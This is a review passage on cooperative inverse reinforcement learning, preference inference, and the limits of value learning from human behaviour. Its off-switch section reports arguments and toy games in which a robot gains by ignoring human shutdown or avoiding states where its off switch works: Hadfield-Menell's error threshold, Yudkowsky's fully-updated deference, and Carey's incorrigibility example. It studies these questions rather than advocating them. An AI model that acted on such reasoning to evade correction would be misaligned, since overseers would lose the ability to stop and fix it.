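Apprenticeship learning is a simple kind of CIRL game in which the robot first learns from the human and then acts alone. If the human behaves like the expert in standard IRL, the robot's best response is to infer a posterior over reward functions and maximise the average reward under it, as Ramachandran and Amir recommend. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that the human can do better by behaving differently from that expert.

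A human and a robot are making office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, with every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

A human who thinks only about the first two items will make two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 0.5, and has reason to make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples infers that $\theta$ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5. The average is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each. At $\theta = 0.49$, the human's options are as follows:

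| Human makes | Value of human's items | Robot makes | Value of robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

Making one of each costs the human 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. For any $\theta$, two staples lead to a total of $92(1 - \theta)$, two paperclips to $92\theta$, and one of each to $1 + 50 = 51$. One of each is therefore best when

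$$51 \ge 92(1-\theta) \quad\text{and}\quad 51 \ge 92\theta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{41}{92} \le \theta \le \frac{51}{92}$$

The interval runs from about 0.446 to 0.554. A robot that expects the human to follow this new rule will still respond the same way, because two staples now imply an average $\theta$ of about 0.22 and one of each implies 0.5. So neither player can gain by changing strategy.

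If the robot knew $\theta$, it would make 50 of each whenever $\theta$ was between 4/9 and 5/9. When the human acts as if alone, the robot chooses wrongly across almost all of that range, a ninth of all possible preferences. When the human teaches, the robot chooses wrongly for about one preference in 400. The example shows that a demonstrator can have good reason to break the assumption behind the robot's inference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do so.

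### Teaching by demonstration

For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised an approximate way to choose an instructive demonstration. The human works out the feature totals that the robot would expect to see if it knew $\theta$, then picks a path that balances high reward against closeness to those totals.

They tested this on a grid where the reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest around one point. The human steered for half the time. The robot then started from a random place and acted on the reward it had inferred with maximum entropy IRL. In one example, the expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive demonstration visited both good areas, and the reward inferred from it was much closer to the true one.

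Across 500 random rewards, instructive demonstrations led to significantly better results on all measures, including how much reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate. The robot lost least when it expected the human to be moderately reliable. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, while one that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many rewards that predict the same path. The "human" in these tests was a program that knew exactly how the robot learned, so the results show how much a very well-informed teacher could gain, but not that people teach this way.

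The theory has a similar limitation, which the paper acknowledges. The optimal pair of policies is the best the players could do if they agreed on it before the game began. Programming both players to follow an agreed policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", since one of them is a person. The paper leaves the problem of how they might coordinate to future work.

### Solving larger games

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed the need to search through the coordinator's rules. The human knows $\theta$, so once the algorithm has a candidate plan for the robot, it can calculate the human's best reply for each $\theta$ directly. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three possible recipes, the time needed for an exact solution fell from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes,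 the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. The new method also works when the human is noisily rational instead of perfectly rational.

In the solution to one game, the human can signal by doing nothing. The human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot begins by preparing meat. A human who wants soup then adds tomatoes, so the robot infers from a pause that the human wants a sandwich. Pairs using CIRL made the right dish every time, while pairs using standard IRL failed in up to half of games. But the signal depends on a shared convention, and if a person who wanted soup stopped to think, the robot might make a sandwich. Malik and colleagues also paired robots with simulated humans who did not teach. The success rate was about 70% if the human was otherwise rational and about 40% if not, compared with over 90% when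 the human taught. A small pilot study suggested that real people do teach to some extent, though Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

Plain IRL can fail in such games even when the human is perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. The person's next block must go at the side for the first shape, but can go at the side or on top for the other. Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 0.3 and sees the person place a block at the side. A person who wanted the other shape would do this half the time, so the probability rises only to $0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5) = 0.46$. If the person wants the first shape, the robot therefore builds the wrong one, and the person has no move that would prevent it. If the robot instead expects the person to teach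 it, it infers that someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top to avoid confusion. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning solves a certain class of games exactly. For games in general, exact solutions are still too slow to compute while a robot is working.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the coordination problem in assistance games, a more recent name for CIRL games. The players meet repeatedly without having agreed on what the human's actions mean. In the paper's solution, the human changes policy only rarely, which gives the assistant time to adapt. In the long run, the two earn on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless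 RP = NP, an unproven equality that would give many hard search problems fast randomised solutions. The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm and the assistant to see the reward after every round, neither of which a household robot could count on.

The largest assistance game so far avoids the coordination problem by replacing the human player with a model of how people behave. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with around ten or fewer in earlier games. A person builds a house from a plan the assistant cannot see, and the assistant tries to help. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next actions, and the assistant uses these predictions to search ahead for useful moves.

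With a simulated human, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only 3%. Real participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They also noticed that it learned from corrections. After they had broken one or two wrong blocks, it removed several others. This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully on an uncertain goal in a large problem. However, the assistant had the advantage of training on a collection of houses with known plans, and no comparable collection of human values exists. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) proposes a version for language-model agents in which goals can change and people express them in ordinary language.

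Laidlaw and colleagues also had to choose a model of the human. Of eight models, the noisily rational one was the worst at predicting what real players would do. It finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. The model that worked best combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people.

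## Whether behaviour can reveal what people value

Laidlaw and colleagues could tell a misplaced block from a deliberate one because they knew the plan of the house each player was building. Observers of ordinary human behaviour have no such plan, and critics of value learning argue that an observer without one cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. These critics accept that IRL works for narrow tasks such as driving a route, but they doubt that it can produce machines that make better decisions than people, or that uncertainty about the reward will keep such machines under human control.

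### Wants and mistakes

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano simplifies the problem as far as possible. An observer with unlimited computing power has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open. More data cannot help, because the table already covers everything the person would do. The observer still needs a model of the person's mistakes to decide which behaviour reflects what the person wants.

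Most IRL methods treat mistakes as random noise added to rational choice. Christiano objects that human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and doubts that describing people's departures from rationality is any easier than describing their behaviour as a whole. Rewarding accurate predictions, the usual way to train a model, does not help identify mistakes, because two models can predict the same actions but classify different ones as mistakes.

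Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that when several explanations fit the data, choosing the simplest is not enough to identify what a person values. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$.

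Suppose that a person chooses B over A. Perhaps the person wants B and always picks the best option. Or perhaps the person wants A and always picks the worst. The second explanation sounds absurd, but it predicts the same choice and is almost as simple. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

The two minus signs cancel, however complicated the person's real biases are. An observer who gives both explanations equal probability has a posterior mean reward of zero, so has no reason to prefer any action.

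Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some of the simplest explanations are ones that nobody would accept, such as that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, or that they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do, mistakes included. A realistic explanation is probably longer because it has to include facts about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation would have to account for differences like this.

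The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture. It depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. The argument about minus signs is stronger because it requires only a language in which reversing a sign takes little code.

People judge what others want and when they make mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and argue that a machine needs some too. Existing IRL methods already make such assumptions. For instance, the noisily rational model rules out a person who always picks the worst option. IRL can therefore still reach conclusions about values, but these depend partly on assumptions that cannot be tested by observing behaviour.

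### When the model of the person is wrong

Jacob Steinhardt and Evans describe how wrong assumptions can lead to wrong inferences in IRL in practice. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes that people know the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, an observer who assumes that people don't forget may conclude that they enjoy resetting it.

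Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A rational agent in this example would do the task on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, a model that assumed the person was noisily rational assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finally did it, the model treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of how much the task mattered returned to roughly its starting value. A model that allowed for procrastination never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

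A model can predict behaviour accurately and still be wrong about what a person values. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. A model that correctly identifies the goal may predict less well if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study which errors in the model of the demonstrator are harmless in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They point out that real behaviour is more complex than any of the standard models. Even a wrong discount factor can matter a great deal. Suppose a person discounts by 0.9 per step and can have a reward of 1 now or a prize worth 2 after ten steps. The prize is worth only $0.9^{10} \times 2 = 0.70$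 now, so the person takes the 1. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and a rational choice will infer that the prize is worth at most $1/0.99^{10} = 1.11$. If a machine with this estimate later has to choose between the prize and something worth 1.5, both available immediately, it will wrongly pass up the prize, which is worth 2 to the person.

### Modelling the mistakes

One reply is to build known biases into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay $d$ is worth $1/(1 + kd)$ of its full value. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now, but prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). When day 30 arrives, the person switches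 to the $100.

"Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" (2016) presents a method that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one example, a person walking to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes into the shop instead. Unless the person's choices are very noisy, the model infers that they prefer the café overall, because they set out for it, but only slightly, because they gave in to the doughnuts. The model also allows for people who foresee the temptation and take a longer route to avoid it.

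Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements in three experiments:

- They showed 120 people the direct walk or the detour, along with earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
- Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing earlier trips. The model and the participants agreed on the three most likely types of explanation, and both rated false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation.
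- Fifty people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 59% that this person preferred the café, and 54% of participants thought so. A model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts.

The 54% had a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so it is weak evidence that most people would agree. A larger limitation is that the experiments tested whether the model's inferences match people's, and people could be wrong about the walker. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such algorithms. The model also covers only the biases its designers chose to include. It assumes that a person's real preference is the one they would have without discounting, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

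Another reply is to watch the same person in many tasks. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the person has a lasting reward, for things like health and obeying the law, and that each task adds a known reward to it. If the observer can design the tasks, it can estimate the lasting reward by letting the person choose, in every state, between staying and leaving for a reference state worth zero. If they stay, the state's lasting reward plus the task's reward must be at least zero. The observer then adjusts the task's reward and repeats the test, halving the range of possible values each time. With rewards between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to estimate every state's reward to within 0.01.

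When the observer cannot choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues give a limit on how often the machine will make a significant mistake and need a new demonstration. With $d$ features and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the limit is

$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

or about 1,065 mistakes for 10 features and a tolerance of 0.1. This largely solves the ordinary form of underdetermination, in which one environment reveals too little. But the proofs assume that every demonstration is optimal. If a person gives in to the same temptation in every task, more tasks will make the temptation look more like a value.

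Even perfect choices can leave ambiguity, as in the block-building game, where a block at the side suited both shapes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's general rule is that if the real goal has $k$ best actions, all of them also among the $m$ best for another goal, and the person is equally likely to choose any of the $k$, then one action raises the odds of the real goal over the other by a factor of only $m/k$.

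*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes that a machine could also infer some of a person's values from their other values. Someone who values their health, for instance, has a reason to value clean air, even if they have never acted on that reason. This could help when there is no behaviour to observe, although the machine would still need to know how people's values relate to one another.

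To settle the dispute about human error, researchers would need to test these methods on people who make systematic mistakes and whose goals are known independently. Such a test is much harder to run for values than for building plans.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

A machine can match a person without identifying which of their actions are mistakes. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as a form of imitation, because it repeatedly searches for remaining differences between the learner and the expert. The learner therefore never outperforms the expert.

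The learner can also do worse than the expert if it cannot copy something the expert does. Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot. The algorithm may treat collecting stars as the mark of a human player, so the learner keeps trying to get one and ends up with few points, even if it could otherwise have matched the human's score. Christiano proposes that the human stop collecting stars and demonstrate a style of play that the learner can copy.

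A machine can do better than people only by correcting their mistakes, which is possible when the mistakes are random. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives orders from a noisily rational human and can disobey them. If the human picks the better of two options 73% of the time, so does an obedient robot. A robot that learns the human's preferences from many orders can eventually pick the better option every time. Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model, a robot that acts on its posterior mean does at least as well as an obedient one, and better whenever the human is not perfectly rational. With a less reliable human, the advantage takes longer to appear but is eventually larger.

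This result does not extend to systematic mistakes that the model omits, because these mistakes do not average out. Christiano expects simple models of error to be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

A wrong reward also becomes more dangerous as a machine gets better at maximising it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses an early proposal to build a machine that maximises signs of human happiness, such as smiles and cheerful voices. Almost everything that has shown these signs so far has been a person, so counting them works fairly well. But a very capable machine could score far higher by making vast numbers of tiny mechanical figures that imitate happiness. The reward fits the cases people have seen, but it fails at its maximum, which is unlike any of them.

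Soares also cites a real case in which a search algorithm had to design a circuit that produced a regular oscillation. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines, a solution nobody had considered.

Like the labelled examples of good and bad outcomes that Soares mainly discusses, human demonstrations cover only a small part of what a powerful machine could do. A cautious machine could ask about the cases its data leave open, but it is hard to know which questions matter. Soares imagines a machine that spends one week asking about wind patterns and another week asking about differences in elevation. It asks whether happy-looking figures need brains only after its programmers have lost interest.

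Imitation avoids much of this danger because the machine stays close to what people actually do. Christiano also doubts that imitation has to stop at human level, since experts could use AI systems to produce better demonstrations than they could alone, though he calls how far this can go "a big open question". The case for inferring rewards would be much stronger if a learned reward still ranked outcomes correctly after a powerful optimiser had searched for ways to exploit it.

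### Would an uncertain machine accept correction?

People could tolerate errors in a learned reward if they could switch the machine off and fix it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that a machine that is uncertain about the reward has a reason to let people switch it off. In their game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to stop it.

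Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot leaves its off switch alone, and the human knows which case holds and decides correctly, the robot acts only when the action is good. The expected value is then $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, which is 4 more than acting at once.

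Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1 - e) \;-\; 0.4 \times 10\,e \;=\; 6 - 10e$$

Deferring is worth 5 when the human's error rate is 10%, and 2 when it is 40%, the same as acting at once. Above 40%, the robot does better to ignore the human. A robot that is certain the action is good has a reason to bypass any human who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

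Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that this incentive disappears as the machine learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument. The robot in the example defers because the human knows whether the action is good. If it could learn this by observing people, it could get the full 6 without deferring, compared with 5 from deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time. A robot that expects to learn enough later also has a reason to avoid being switched off now. If some uncertainty remains that no evidence can resolve, the robot would act on the average of the remaining possibilities instead of deferring. Losing the incentive to defer does no harm unless the machine's assumptions lead it to the wrong values, in which case it is dangerous.

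In an exchange published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Russell replied that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior ruled out the true one. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If it learned a slightly wrong goal that still gave people 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably be much better off than without the machine. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can be long before it is certain. In his view, every learning rule anyone knows how to write down would by then have led it far from human values. The article concludes that they disagree mainly about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model that people cannot correct.

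Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error could stop a robot from responding to human behaviour. In one game, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. The robot has a 10% chance of a sign error that makes it read −50 as +54. A robot with the error calculates that the risky action is better in both cases, so nothing the human does can change its choice. There is therefore a 5% chance that the robot has the error and takes the risky action when it is worth −50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the human's overall expected value is negative.

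An off switch does not help if the faulty robot can ignore it. If the robot has to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down when it disobeys, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the robot can avoid the states in which the switch works. A large reward for shutting down does not solve the problem either, because even a robot without the error would then shut itself down. Carey argues that an off switch is most needed when the designers have made a mistake, and the theorems about deference assume they have not.

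Milli and colleagues had already found that a robot disobeys too often when its model leaves out features that the human cares about. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient, so they recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also propose treating early disobedience as a warning sign. One type of robot should almost always obey its first order, so disobedience at that stage suggests that its model is missing something. Carey replies that a safeguard against some errors does not protect the machine from others, and that reasoning over every possible reward is computationally intractable.

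This evidence comes from theory and small simulated games. The examples support Carey's point that uncertainty about the reward is no substitute for a working off switch. Whether uncertainty is useful alongside an off switch depends on how well designers can cover the values people might have, and these games cannot show how well they can do that.

### Learning from comparisons

In the approach that became widespread, people judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to predict the answers, then trained the agent to maximise the reward that the network assigned. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) developed this into a research programme for alignment, based on learning a reward from a user's feedback and then optimising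 it. Developers later used versions of the method to train chatbots.

A person can often recognise a good performance that they could not give themselves, so a machine that learns from people's comparisons of two clips can learn to do better than its teacher. But the usual model of these comparisons is the noisily rational one from IRL, applied to each clip's total reward, so it still treats human mistakes as noise. If people consistently prefer answers that sound confident, for example, the network will learn to reward confidence.

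Researchers have also applied IRL directly to language models. The text so far is the state, the next word is the action, and good answers written by people are the demonstrations. A reward learned from these demonstrations can score new answers, but many different rewards would explain the same demonstrations.
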